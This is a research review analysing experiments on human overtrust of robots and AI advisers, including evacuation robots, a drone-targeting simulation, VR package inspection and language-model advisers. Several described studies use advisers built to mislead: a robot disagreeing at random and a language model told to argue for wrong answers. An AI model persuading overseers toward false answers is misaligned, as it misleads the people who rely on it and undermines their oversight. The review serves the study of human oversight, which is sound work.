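In the virtual office, the earlier detour reduced the share of people who followed the robot by 15 percentage points when it led and by 8 when it pointed. With about 60 people in each group, either drop could be due to chance. Much of the contrast between the emergency maze and the fire may therefore come from the kind of mistake the robot made. A detour on the way to a meeting is weaker evidence that a robot doesn't know the fire exits than an earlier failure to find an exit. Not everyone regards such a detour as a failure, either. In pilot studies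 for the virtual office, only 64% of people rated the robot's performance on that route as bad.

People in the real building were still much more willing to follow the robot than people in the virtual office, whether or not it had erred. The robot's physical presence could explain the difference, but so could the smoke, or that the physical robot pointed to an exit and not to another robot. When people saw others running the other way, only 45% followed a leading robot that had made no mistake, and 12% followed one that had. A mistake deterred people most when they could see an alternative, and the people in the staged fire had no crowd to follow.

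Clearer directions probably don't explain the higher rate in the building. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a comparison in which people understood a robot's gestures and signs about equally well whether they saw a simulated robot, a video of a real one or the robot itself. This narrow measure doesn't support the hopeful view that a body helps people understand an agent, although understanding where a robot is pointing is much easier than working out whether it is right.

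### Why people followed

The researchers favor the explanation that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Some participants said they followed it because of its "Emergency Guide Robot" sign, according to Engadget, and most said they trusted it. This kind of authority comes from the robot's apparent job and doesn't require a body. A wall panel with the same words and a moving arrow might have had some of it.

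Trust in the people who ran the building could have worked in much the same way. People who see an emergency robot in an office may assume that someone responsible for fire safety installed and tested it. They may also assume that a university wouldn't put them in danger. Either assumption would explain why the detour did so little to reduce their trust in the robot, because a robot can be bad at finding conference rooms and still have the right fire exits in its memory. Robinette, Li and colleagues reasonably found it worrying that people still believed in the robot's stated purpose after it had made mistakes in a related task, although the belief isn't absurd.

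Politeness fits the evidence less well. It should have been weakest when an experimenter had just said the robot was broken, yet all five people in that group followed it. Polite people should also have gone into the dark room, but only two of six did. The two who stood beside the robot may have been reluctant to leave it, or confused. The researchers also considered that people may have thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study, which would again be compliance with the experimenter.

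It is harder to dismiss the possibility that participants followed the robot because they didn't believe in the fire. They gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their reported confusion did change noticeably. The people in the maze were obviously in no danger either, and half of them stopped following a robot that had failed, so disbelief alone can't make people keep following a robot. But they had a game to win, and following a bad guide would make them lose. In the building, someone who thought the smoke was fake lost nothing by following the robot, because it didn't matter which door they used.

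Real fear might instead have made people more dependent on the robot. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, suggest that danger may increase overtrust, perhaps because people in a serious situation want to share responsibility for the outcome. The low realism scores and the maze results count against this. In the maze, 85% of people chose the robot in the first round when the stakes were a bonus, compared with 70% when the stakes were simulated survival. Many in the survival version said they didn't want to put their life in the hands of a machine.

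Attention may also explain why people followed the robot. Wagner reports that few participants noticed the exit sign and that they focused on the robot. If so, many of them never weighed the robot against the sign, and their failure was one of monitoring more than of deference. Similarly, people in the health interviews remembered less of what a robot told them when it was in the room. A robot with lights and moving arms is built to attract attention, which leaves people with less for other things. Still, the participants had walked in through the other door not long before, so they didn't need a sign to know it was there.

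People who notice a danger may not act on it, either. Wagner also describes interviews held after Serena Booth's experiment with the robot that asked to enter student residences. Fifteen people said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in.

### Later evacuation tests

A larger physical experiment has since confirmed that people readily follow evacuation robots. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm while 112 people were taking part in what they thought was another study. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed. The experiment mainly compared individuals with groups, and two ways of designing the robots, so it is stronger evidence that people follow robots than that they forgive robots' mistakes. If nearly everyone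 follows an evacuation robot in a real building, it isn't very surprising that a group of 13 in the staged fire all did so after a clumsy detour.

Physical evacuations are hard to run because the emergency has to be convincing without endangering anyone, and word spreads quickly on a campus. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) acknowledges that the researchers' earlier work left many factors unexplored, and uses virtual reality to test more of them. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023) describe a design that addresses several weaknesses of the staged fire. The participant first meets a physical robot, either a humanoid or a less humanlike machine, then puts on a headset and tours two virtual university buildings with a virtual version of the robot.

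In the first building, the robot tells participants that they can go anywhere and leave by any exit, then has them lead the way out, so that they don't assume the study requires them to follow it. In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. The robot then gives a series of bad recommendations, ending by trying to lead the participant to a distant exit near the gunman and away from closer ones that other people have used to escape. A comparison group gets no guidance, because its robot announces an emergency and powers down.

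This design supplies the missing baseline and an instruction that is actually wrong. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants take the simulated attack seriously and behave much as people did in the physical tests. The two robots being compared differ in human-likeness, which some of the same researchers have also studied in a drone experiment. Because both robots are virtual during the attack, the design can't show what physical presence adds.

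Even an on-screen robot can regain people's trust with a well-timed message. In simulations that Wagner describes, a robot took people on a roundabout route and then tried to repair their trust, for example by apologising, promising to do better or saying that its exit was closer. In one comparison, the measure of trust was 23% when the robot gave the message soon after its mistake and 70% when it did so just before people chose an exit, although it was no more reliable in the second case. An overseer who hears an apology just before deciding may therefore become much more willing to accept the robot's next instruction, despite having learned very little about whether to accept it.

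### How overtrust grows over weeks

The people in the staged fire had known the robot for only a few minutes. Ullrich and colleagues studied how trust changes over a longer period by asking 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a 28-day safari. Each day they chose between an enjoyable trip into the jungle and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the feeding and call for help if it had failed. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth week, when a check on any of those days would have saved the cat.

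| | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average checks per week | n/a | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Trust rose and checking fell for as long as the robot worked, and 58% of the cats died. In the third week, people checked an average of 2.3 times, or about once every three days, which would have caught the failure in time if the checks had been evenly spaced. If everyone had checked at that rate but on random days, only about 30% of the cats would have died. Some people must have checked often while many others hardly checked at all, so an average can make oversight look safer than it is.

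Before the safari, half the participants watched a video of the robot botching a meal and half watched one of it succeeding. The first group began with much lower trust, 3.5 compared with 6.5, but after one good week the scores were 6.8 and 7.6. The video had no significant effect on how often people checked or on how many cats died, and neither did good or bad customer reviews.

The participants behaved this way without a robot in the room. They saw it only in videos, and those who took part online behaved much like those who came to the laboratory. The cat was imaginary and the trips were shown in pictures, so people might have been more careful with a real pet. Ullrich and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that the test was unfair, since anyone would trust a machine after three perfect weeks. But an overseer of a reliable machine faces the same situation, and the machine's good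 record makes the checks feel pointless.

The gradual growth of trust can't explain what participants did in the staged fire, because half of them had no good experience with the robot. To keep gradually growing trust from becoming overtrust, Ullrich and colleagues suggest that a machine could fail harmlessly on purpose at regular intervals, like a coffee maker that overfills every third cup, though they admit that this would annoy users and harm the manufacturer's reputation. The staged fire gives another reason to doubt the idea, since thirteen people had just watched the robot fail harmlessly and a few minutes later all of them took the exit it pointed to.

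## Changing a decision to fire after a robot disagrees

The staged fire experiment couldn't separate the effect of the robot's body from the effects of the smoke or a plausible exit. Alan Wagner, who worked on that experiment, later worked on a drone simulation that better isolated the body's effect. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people decided whether to fire a missile, and a humanoid robot disagreed with them at random. The robot was either in the room or projected at life size. People changed their answers more than half the time when it disagreed, and its physical presence made no detectable difference. But the experiment was too small to rule out an effect that would matter in practice.

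### The task

The 135 participants in Experiment 1 came from a university. Most were women, and their average age was about 21. Each sent a simulated drone to 12 destinations. At each destination, eight grey aerial photographs of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember which mark it had.

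Participants gave a first answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The robot then gave its opinion, and they answered and rated their confidence again. After one more comment from the robot, they chose to fire or withdraw.

The robot disagreed with half of the participants' first answers, regardless of whether they were right, so its advice was useless. Participants didn't know this, and they never found out whether any of their answers were right. The robot had told them that it could process such images but made mistakes, and that they would make the final decisions. It had also agreed with them in a practice round.

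To get people to take the decision seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike does. They also said that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so that never firing would not be a safe choice.

The robot was a RoboThespian, a 1.75-metre humanoid with moving arms and a face projected from inside its head. Sixty-six people saw the physical robot, which sat out of reach, two metres from the table. The other 69 saw an animated version at the same height and almost the same distance. Both turned towards the photographs as if looking at them, gestured, and commented on people's choices, for example by thanking them for changing their minds.

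This task is closer to oversight than moving books or following a robot down a hallway, because participants were asked to judge and made the final decision. It is still an unusual kind of oversight, because the evidence was gone by the time the robot spoke, whereas the technician at the water works can look at the pressure gauge again.

### How many correct answers people gave up

First answers were right 72.1% of the time. People kept 98.8% of their answers when the robot agreed, but changed 58.3% when it disagreed, and their accuracy on those trials fell to 53.8%.

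UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's own account, says about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds. The percentages count decisions, so they don't show how many people changed their minds. The account also puts accuracy after the robot's advice at about 50%, which is roughly right for cases where the robot disagreed. Accuracy across all 12 destinations was about 63%, because it barely fell when the robot randomly agreed.

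The published figures are enough to work out which answers people abandoned. Let a be the share of correct answers they changed and b the share of wrong ones. If first answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as they were overall, then:

0.721a + 0.279b = 0.583

0.721(1 − a) + 0.279b = 0.538

The solution is a ≈ 0.53 and b ≈ 0.72. Out of every 100 disagreements, this gives:

| First answer | Number | Kept | Changed |
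|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72 | 34 | 38 |
| Wrong | 28 | 8 | 20 |

The assumption is reasonable because the photographs came in random order and the robot disagreed regardless of accuracy. The solution also fits the paper's statistical model, which estimates that the odds of changing a wrong answer are 2.3 times the odds of changing a right one. The ratio in the table is about 2.2.

People kept some ability to judge the robot's advice. They ended up 54% correct, compared with the 46% they would have reached by changing the same number of answers at random. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity to the robot's bad advice was about 0.5, which is poor but above zero. They would still have done better by keeping every first answer, which would have left them 72% correct, because their changes fixed 20 errors and introduced 38 new ones.

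Confidence helped people choose which answers to keep. Those who kept their first answer had rated their confidence in it at 66 on average, compared with 49 for those who switched. Switching didn't make people more confident, as their ratings afterwards averaged 48. People whose answer the robot happened to agree with became 16 points more confident, though its agreement gave them no good reason to be.

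Participants were also more willing to change an answer of "enemy" than one of "ally", with odds about 1.6 times as high. The odds of reversing a decision to fire were about 2.1 times those of reversing a decision not to fire. It was therefore easier to talk people out of killing than into it, which is somewhat reassuring, although under the simulation's rules sparing an enemy also led to civilian deaths.

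### Was it unreasonable to listen?

People trusted the robot too much, but it is less clear whether they reasoned badly. If someone half remembers seeing a tick and a robot built for image analysis says it was a tilde, they have some reason to switch. In Experiment 2, people rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If those ratings had been accurate, it would have been sensible to defer to the robot when unsure.

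Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time, but that much disagreement is only weak evidence of a fault. Suppose a robot is right 90% of the time and its partner 72% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on about 32% of trials, and about one time in six they will disagree on at least half of 12 trials. People who think they are guessing should expect even a perfect robot to disagree with them half the time, so for them the disagreements are no evidence at all. Many participants may have thought they were guessing, since their average confidence in their first answers was only 55 out of 100.

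The researchers think people switched because they believed the robot was competent, and weren't simply conforming or obeying it as an authority. People who rated the robot as more intelligent did change more answers. But they gave those ratings after the task, and someone who has just taken a robot's advice several times has a motive to think it intelligent. The ratings therefore fit the researchers' explanation but do little to rule out conformity or obedience.

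### How strong the null result is

The researchers had predicted that the robot would have more influence when it was physically present. Their main test was whether the difference between the robot's agreeing and disagreeing was larger in that condition. The estimated interaction was −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.44 to 1.20.

Those numbers must be on the log-odds scale, because the same model gives 5.29 for the effect of the robot's disagreement, and a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. The raw percentages of changed answers give a log odds ratio of about 4.7, which is close enough to 5.29 given that the model also allows for differences between people. Converted to odds ratios, the interval for the interaction runs from about 0.24 to 3.3. Presence could have changed the influence of the robot's disagreement by a factor of three in either direction without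 the test detecting it.

The interval is so wide partly because the test also depends on trials where the robot agreed. People changed only 1.2% of their answers on those trials, or about ten answers in the whole experiment, which is too few to compare two groups precisely.

The trials where the robot disagreed are more informative, and the paper's table seems to include an estimate for them. The table's notes list agreement as the baseline, but then the intercept would imply that people changed about a fifth of their answers after the robot agreed. The numbers make sense only if disagreement was the baseline. In that case, the embodiment row gives the effect of presence when the robot disagreed, an odds ratio of about 1.25 (interval 0.74 to 2.08).

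That result is more precise, and it leans slightly towards more deference to the physical robot. If people changed 58% of their answers with the projected robot, the interval would allow anything from about 51% to 74% with the physical one. The experiment had a good chance of detecting only a large effect, such as a rise from 55% to 72%, so it is fair evidence against a large effect of presence but very little evidence against a moderate one. It would probably have missed a rise of ten percentage points, which would matter a great deal to anyone choosing how to present a targeting adviser.

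Physical presence might slightly increase deference because the robot seems more intelligent in person. People rated the intelligence of the robot in the room at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for the projection (p = 0.039). They also rated it as slightly more alive, though not as more humanlike or likeable. The gap in intelligence is about a third of a standard deviation, and when the robot disagreed, each standard deviation in rated intelligence was associated with an increase of 0.55 in the log odds of changing an answer. If the higher ratings caused people to switch, presence would raise the share of changed answers by about five percentage points in this way, which is very close to what an odds ratio of 1.25 implies. The match may be a coincidence, and with five scales to compare, one or two small differences could be due to chance. Still, the null result is compatible with a small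 effect of this kind.

The researchers also didn't use their main model to test whether a robot's presence changed how well people told good advice from bad. A robot in the room could have led people to keep more of their correct answers and give up more of their wrong ones without altering the overall share of changed answers. The researchers have made their data public, so somebody could check, but splitting such a small sample would make the margins of error even wider.

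### A humanoid, a talking box and a text box

The researchers had expected presence to have an effect because of earlier experiments such as Bainbridge and colleagues' book task. They suggest that their robot was so humanlike that this masked any effect of presence. In Experiment 2, which examined human-likeness, 423 American adults (average age 42) did the same task online.

All three robots were on screen. The first was the animated humanoid from Experiment 1. The second was a motionless device with cameras, which had the same voice and made the same remarks. The third looked like the second and explained the task aloud, but then showed its advice only in a text box.

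| | Humanoid | Talking device | Device with text box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 146 | 139 | 138 |
| Answers changed when it disagreed | 67.9% | 68.9% | 65.1% |
| Rated human-likeness (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.54 | 2.30 |
| Rated intelligence (1–5) | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.97 |

The humanoid, with its face and gestures, did no better than the talking device. Both did slightly better than the text box, so Holbrook and colleagues concluded that humanlike conversation modestly increases trust, largely regardless of appearance.

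Even that modest conclusion may be too strong. The gap between the humanoid and the text box is 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 7 points if every decision is treated as independent. Allowing for several decisions by each person would widen that interval. The paper reports a significant interaction (p = 0.011), but this test again compares trials where the robot disagreed with trials where it agreed. People changed only 2.2% of their answers after agreement, and much of the effect may come from those rare changes. For the disagreements alone, the model appears to give p = 0.33.

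People also saw the robots as more alike than their designs were. On a five-point scale, the humanoid scored only 0.3 points higher for human-likeness than a box that printed its verdicts. Experiment 2 therefore provides little evidence about agents that people see as truly humanlike.

It does make the swamping explanation less convincing. If the humanoid's appearance had caused most of the deference in Experiment 1, a plain device should have had much less influence, but it had almost as much. People in Experiment 1 also could have deferred more than they did, since they kept 42% of their answers when the robot disagreed. A more direct test would compare the plain device in the room with the same device on a screen, which neither experiment did.

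A simpler explanation is that people wanted information because they had forgotten the mark, and the robot offered an answer. A projected robot can do that just as well as a physical one two metres away.

Overall, people in Experiment 2 changed 67.3% of their answers when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. These figures imply that people changed 70% of their correct answers and 62% of their wrong ones, but the paper reports that they were less likely to change correct answers. Both could be true only if first answers were far more accurate than usual on the trials where the robot disagreed, which is unlikely because its advice was random. One of the published figures may be wrong, so the split from Experiment 1 shouldn't be assumed to hold in Experiment 2.

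### Without feedback or a text-only adviser

Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right. The researchers withheld feedback on purpose, because people often have to act before anyone knows the truth, as in emergency triage. The experiment therefore measured trust in a robot whose track record was unknown. It can't show whether people would have stopped listening after seeing the robot fail, or whether they would have kept trusting a robot in the room for longer than a projected one after a failure. All the robots were also equally unreliable, so the experiment can't show whether people defer more to more reliable agents.

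The lack of a text-only agent matters more for the question of bodies. The device with the text box comes closest, but people saw a machine and had heard it speak. If people had also changed 60% of their answers after reading the same advice from an unseen program, their deference would have had little to do with robots.

In other experiments with written advice, people changed their decisions much less often. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They used the design of *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from that paper's public survey. Participants gave an answer, read advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. When the algorithm was wrong, members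 of the public switched to its answer in an estimated 18% of trials and cadets in 8%.

Those figures are not directly comparable with the 53% of correct answers that people gave up for the robot, so the difference should not be attributed to its body. The estimates cover the easier trials, where people could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide, and people had practised with feedback. The percentages also seem to include trials on which the first answer already matched the wrong advice, so people could not switch to it. The share of correct answers that people abandoned was therefore probably higher than these percentages.

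Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made little difference in either group. But the cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when they read that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had no information about testing, only the robot's own remark that it could be wrong.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports that the advice had no detectable effect. In the study, 81 Australian officer cadets watched short films of a person approaching friendly troops and were asked to shoot only if they saw hostile intent. Some films had correct or incorrect labels like those of an AI vision system. The cadets apparently relied on what they saw themselves. They had been told that the labels might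 be wrong, but the robot had told people in the drone simulation much the same, so a warning alone doesn't explain the difference between the two results. The cadets' ability to see the rifle or the camera for themselves probably explains more of it.

Soldiers can also trust an algorithm too little. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but explanations of its advice reduced that distrust.

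None of these experiments varied the adviser's body. Apart from the public sample in the aircraft study, their participants were soldiers or cadets, with more relevant training than the students and online workers who faced the robot. Still, the experiments show that people don't normally defer heavily to just any machine that gives advice about killing. How much they defer seems to depend largely on whether they can check the evidence.

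One remedy that Holbrook and colleagues propose is to make people deliberate before they see an AI's recommendation. Their participants had already done something similar, since they could look at the unmarked photograph for as long as they liked and committed to an answer before the robot spoke. More time to think doesn't help people recall a mark they have forgotten, but a second look at the original photograph would have shown it to them.

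## Inspecting packages with a robot on a screen or in virtual reality

Rodriguez, Deep and colleagues (2023), in *Validating Trust in Human-Robot Interaction Through Virtual Reality*, came closer to testing error-checking directly than the drone simulation, in which people never found out whether the robot's advice was good. They had 119 people inspect packages with the help of a robotic crane, varied how often the crane was right, and gave people feedback on their work. About half the participants used an ordinary computer screen and the rest wore a virtual reality headset. The crane's reliability clearly affected how far people followed it, while the headset made little difference. They nevertheless conclude that people defer more to an embodied agent, but the result behind this isn't statistically significant and may come from only 27 people.

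### A noisy scanner and a crane with an alarm

Each participant played a quality inspector who had to send a package if it held the item ordered and reject it if it didn't. The crane delivered the package closed. A scanner showed the contents through heavy visual noise, and people in pilot tests read the scans correctly about 70% of the time. After the participant's first decision, the crane either sounded an alarm, meaning it had detected the wrong item, or gave no signal. The participant could then change the decision but could no longer use the scanner.

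Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, a doctoral dissertation, describes the same experiment in more detail. Participants earned $10 plus two cents for every point they scored. The points for each order fell steadily over the first ten seconds:

| | Sent | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Package matches the order | +5, falling to +1 | 0, falling to −2 |
| Package doesn't match | −1, falling to −5 | +2, falling to 0 |

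The average bonus was $3.46, or about 1.8 points per order.

Each participant completed four blocks of 24 orders, each with a crane of a different colour. The cranes were right 100%, 91%, 75% and 50% (chance level) of the time. Participants knew that the cranes could make mistakes but not how often. Halfway through each block, they saw a report on their speed and their right and wrong decisions.

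### How far people followed the crane

The experiment's two main measures were reliance, which is sending a package when no alarm sounds, and compliance, which is rejecting a package when one does. These measure how often people went along with the crane, but not how well they caught its mistakes. Rejecting a package after an alarm counts as compliance whether the alarm was correct or false, and d′ and c can't be calculated without separating the two cases.

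Reliance, compliance and how often people switched their first decision to match the crane all varied strongly with the crane's reliability. None of the three differed significantly between the screen and the headset. The headset also didn't make people significantly better at ranking the four cranes by reliability. Overall, their rankings separated the two best cranes from the two worst, but not the 75% crane from the one that was no better than a coin toss.

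The halfway report seemed to raise reliance and lower compliance with the 91% crane, and to do the opposite with the 50% crane. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that people found the 91% crane good enough and began sending more packages to save time. But everyone received the same packages and the same crane errors in the same order, and the 91% crane gave only one false alarm. If that came in the second half of the block, people who correctly overruled it would have lowered the compliance score without changing their attitude to the crane.

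### The evidence for more deference

Rodriguez and colleagues measured deference by counting the orders on which a participant both scanned the package and decided within two seconds, which they took as a sign that the person was simply following the crane. The dissertation also gives a different definition, in which the person finished within two seconds without using the scanner. The second definition is more plausible, because the researchers recorded the scanner as used only if someone viewed it for more than two seconds, which would make it impossible to finish the order within two seconds.

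These quick decisions became more common after the halfway report, and the increase was larger with the headset. The paper describes this difference (F(1, 25) = 3.43, p = 0.07) as near-significant in its results section but calls the increase statistically significant in its conclusion. Even a significant result would have shown only that deferral grew faster with the headset, since the two groups didn't differ significantly overall.

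The 25 is also surprisingly small. It should be two less than the number of people in the test, so with 119 people in two groups it should be 117, as it is in the experiment's other tests of this kind. A value of 25 implies 27 people. It could be a misprint, but it appears in both tests of deferral, in both the paper and the dissertation. Perhaps the analysis dropped most participants because their deferral data had gaps. In that case, the remaining 27 might not be typical of the whole group. With only 27 people across two groups, the test would also have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

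Other results suggest that people did not defer more in virtual reality. People in both groups most often chose the alarm as the most useful source of information, but those who wore the headset chose their own scanner more often than the other group did. Rodriguez's statistical model of the whole experiment also links the headset to slightly fewer switches towards the crane's advice.

### When a quick decision was a good one

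Even if people made more quick decisions with the headset, they weren't necessarily trusting the crane too much. The pay scheme rewarded speed so heavily that following the crane without looking was often the best strategy. In pilot tests, people told to use the scanner took at least four seconds per order. The table compares the average points for someone who takes four seconds and relies on the scanner with the average for someone who decides in two seconds. It assumes that the scanner is right 70% of the time for both kinds of package, and that half the packages match their orders, as the cranes' error counts imply.

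| Strategy | 100% crane | 91% crane | 75% crane | 50% crane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the crane after two seconds | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Rely on the scanner after four seconds | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Send everything after two seconds | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Following the crane was the best of these strategies for every crane except the one that was right only 50% of the time. With that crane, sending every package without inspecting it earned slightly more than careful inspection. Using the scanner first and then weighing its result against the 75% crane wouldn't have helped much, because unless the scan was unusually clear, the crane was more likely to be right when the two disagreed. A quick decision could therefore mean that someone was sensibly relying on an accurate crane, trusting a bad one too much, or gambling regardless of the crane.

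Rodriguez also reports that people's trust was better calibrated with the headset. But he counts trust as well calibrated when the share of quick, deferred decisions equals the crane's reliability. By this standard, people should defer to the coin-toss crane half the time, even though it gave them no useful information and they had no reason to defer to it. With the better cranes, people deferred less often than this standard, so extra quick decisions automatically counted as better calibration.

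### What else the headset changed

Both groups worked with a computer-generated crane that had no face. The headset made the crane seem to share the participant's space, but participants wearing it also had to pick up trays and handle the scanner with motion-tracked controllers, while those at a screen clicked with a mouse. The headset group rated the work as more physically demanding and more rushed, which might have made them hurry regardless of what they thought of the crane.

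The two versions also recorded use of the scanner differently. The screen version recorded whether people clicked to open it. The virtual reality version recorded whether it was near the centre of the display, because the headset couldn't track eye movements. Someone in virtual reality who read the scanner from the corner of an eye could be recorded as not using it, and someone at a screen who opened it and looked away could be recorded as using it. Both errors would make deferral look more common with the headset.

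The researchers also did not assign people to the two versions at random. They recruited them through separate advertisements, one of which targeted headset owners. Of the 59 people in the headset group, 30 played video games for more than 12 hours a week, compared with 17 of the 60 in the screen group. All 12 people aged 45 or older were in the screen group. Experienced players may make faster decisions. This could also explain why people scored better with the 91% crane in virtual reality than on a screen, which would otherwise be a point in favour of embodiment.

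### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would keep the package task but change only the agent's form. Researchers would recruit all participants from the same pool, assign them at random, and seat them in the same room with the same mouse and scanner. The agent would recommend sending or rejecting each of 200 packages, and 40 of its recommendations would be wrong. Participants would approve or overrule each recommendation and could use the scanner until they decided.

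One group would only read the recommendations. A second would see the same words while an avatar spoke them and looked towards the package. A third would have a physical robot beside the desk, with the avatar's face, voice and movements. Comparing the robot with the avatar would isolate the effect of physical presence as far as possible. Comparing the avatar with the text would combine the effects of a face and a voice, so a fourth group that heard only the voice would help separate them.

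The pay should reward catching errors, not speed. If missing an error cost participants four times as much as wrongly overruling the agent, the best criterion would be zero, because the agent is right four times as often as it is wrong. Participants with a criterion above zero would defer too much, and those below zero too little.

The researchers would then calculate each person's d′ and c. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) scored advice-taking in a similar way across ten datasets from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. If a rejection counts as stepping in, those averages give a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about −0.63, which means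 they overruled the AI too readily.

Several of the robot experiments described so far were too small to detect modest effects, and few researchers in the field report checking for this. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 68 experimental papers from two robotics conferences and found that only five included a power analysis, which estimates a study's chance of detecting an effect of a given size. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) suggests 0.4 standard deviations as a first estimate of the smallest effect worth looking for in psychology.

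For an overseer like the one at the water works, raising the criterion by 0.2 would reduce the share of errors caught from 70% to 63%, which seems large enough to matter. If people's measured criteria have a standard deviation of about 0.5, that shift is 0.4 standard deviations, the same as Brysbaert's figure. The two main comparisons would be avatar with text and robot with avatar, each on both d′ and c. The experiment would need about 140 people per form, or 420 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size after correcting for four tests. The voice-only group would add 140. Even a null result would be informative, because the 95% confidence interval for a difference in criterion would extend only about 0.12 either side of the estimate.

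The assumed standard deviation is a guess that a pilot study would need to check. If it were 0.7, the experiment would need nearly twice as many people. Having everyone work with all three forms could reduce the number of people to a little over 70, if people's scores with different forms had a correlation of 0.5. But people might carry their opinion of the agent from one form to the next, even if each form had its own name and colour.

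An agent that is wrong a fifth of the time is also much less reliable than most agents people would deploy. A study using an agent that errs once in a hundred decisions would test automation complacency better, but each person would have to judge 4,000 packages to see 40 errors.

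## The same assistant as text, voice, avatar or robot

Language models have made it easier to compare an agent's forms, because the same program can write its answers, speak them aloud, or speak them through an avatar or a robot. The experiments so far give little reason to think that overtrust requires a face or a body. People readily give up correct answers when a text-only agent advises them to, and adding a face or a body changes their stated trust only slightly, and not always in the same direction. Text does have the practical advantage that an overseer can reread it. But hardly anyone has counted how many of an agent's errors people notice when it uses each form.

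### A text-only adviser that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how people treat a text-only adviser with a good, mixed or bad record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then exchanged text messages with an adviser about five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards.

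The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many people switched to its answer in the fifth conversation. Some participants had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, and others had not.

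| Experiment | Own answer to the last question | Feedback? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (conversations only) | Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not used | 21% |
| 3 (conversations only) | Sure and correct | No | 38% | not used | 48% |
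| 4 (language model only) | Sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | not used |

With feedback, people followed an adviser with a good record more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no significant difference. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to the conditions in Experiment 3 and found the same result. They also made people harder to persuade by choosing a last question that each person had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Nearly half the people without feedback still changed their answer on the advice of an adviser that had been wrong every time.

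People trusted the adviser from the start of the five conversations. In Experiment 4, they deferred to the language model in 83% of their first disagreements with it, before it had any track record. Feedback about its mistakes then lowered their trust.

In Experiment 1, feedback made people warier of an adviser with a bad record, but they still couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong. In the last conversation, they rejected 18% of false answers and 24% of true ones. In signal detection theory, rejecting a false answer is a hit and rejecting a true one is a false alarm, so these rates give a sensitivity of about −0.2 and a criterion of about 0.81. The gap between 18% and 24% could easily be due to chance, so their sensitivity was effectively zero.

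Participants were better at telling true answers from false ones when they were confident in their own answer. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 50% sure of their own answer were only about one percentage point more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. For people who were 90% sure, the difference was about 17 points. This suggests that a technician who knows the plant well is more likely to catch an agent's errors than someone who consults the agent because they don't know the answer.

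Some people in Experiment 3 saw only one line stating the adviser's answer, instead of having a conversation. In the last round, 17% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. An agent's wording can therefore have a large effect even when the agent has no voice, face or body. Researchers who let a robot talk more than its text version could easily mistake the effect of the extra talk for an effect of the robot's body.

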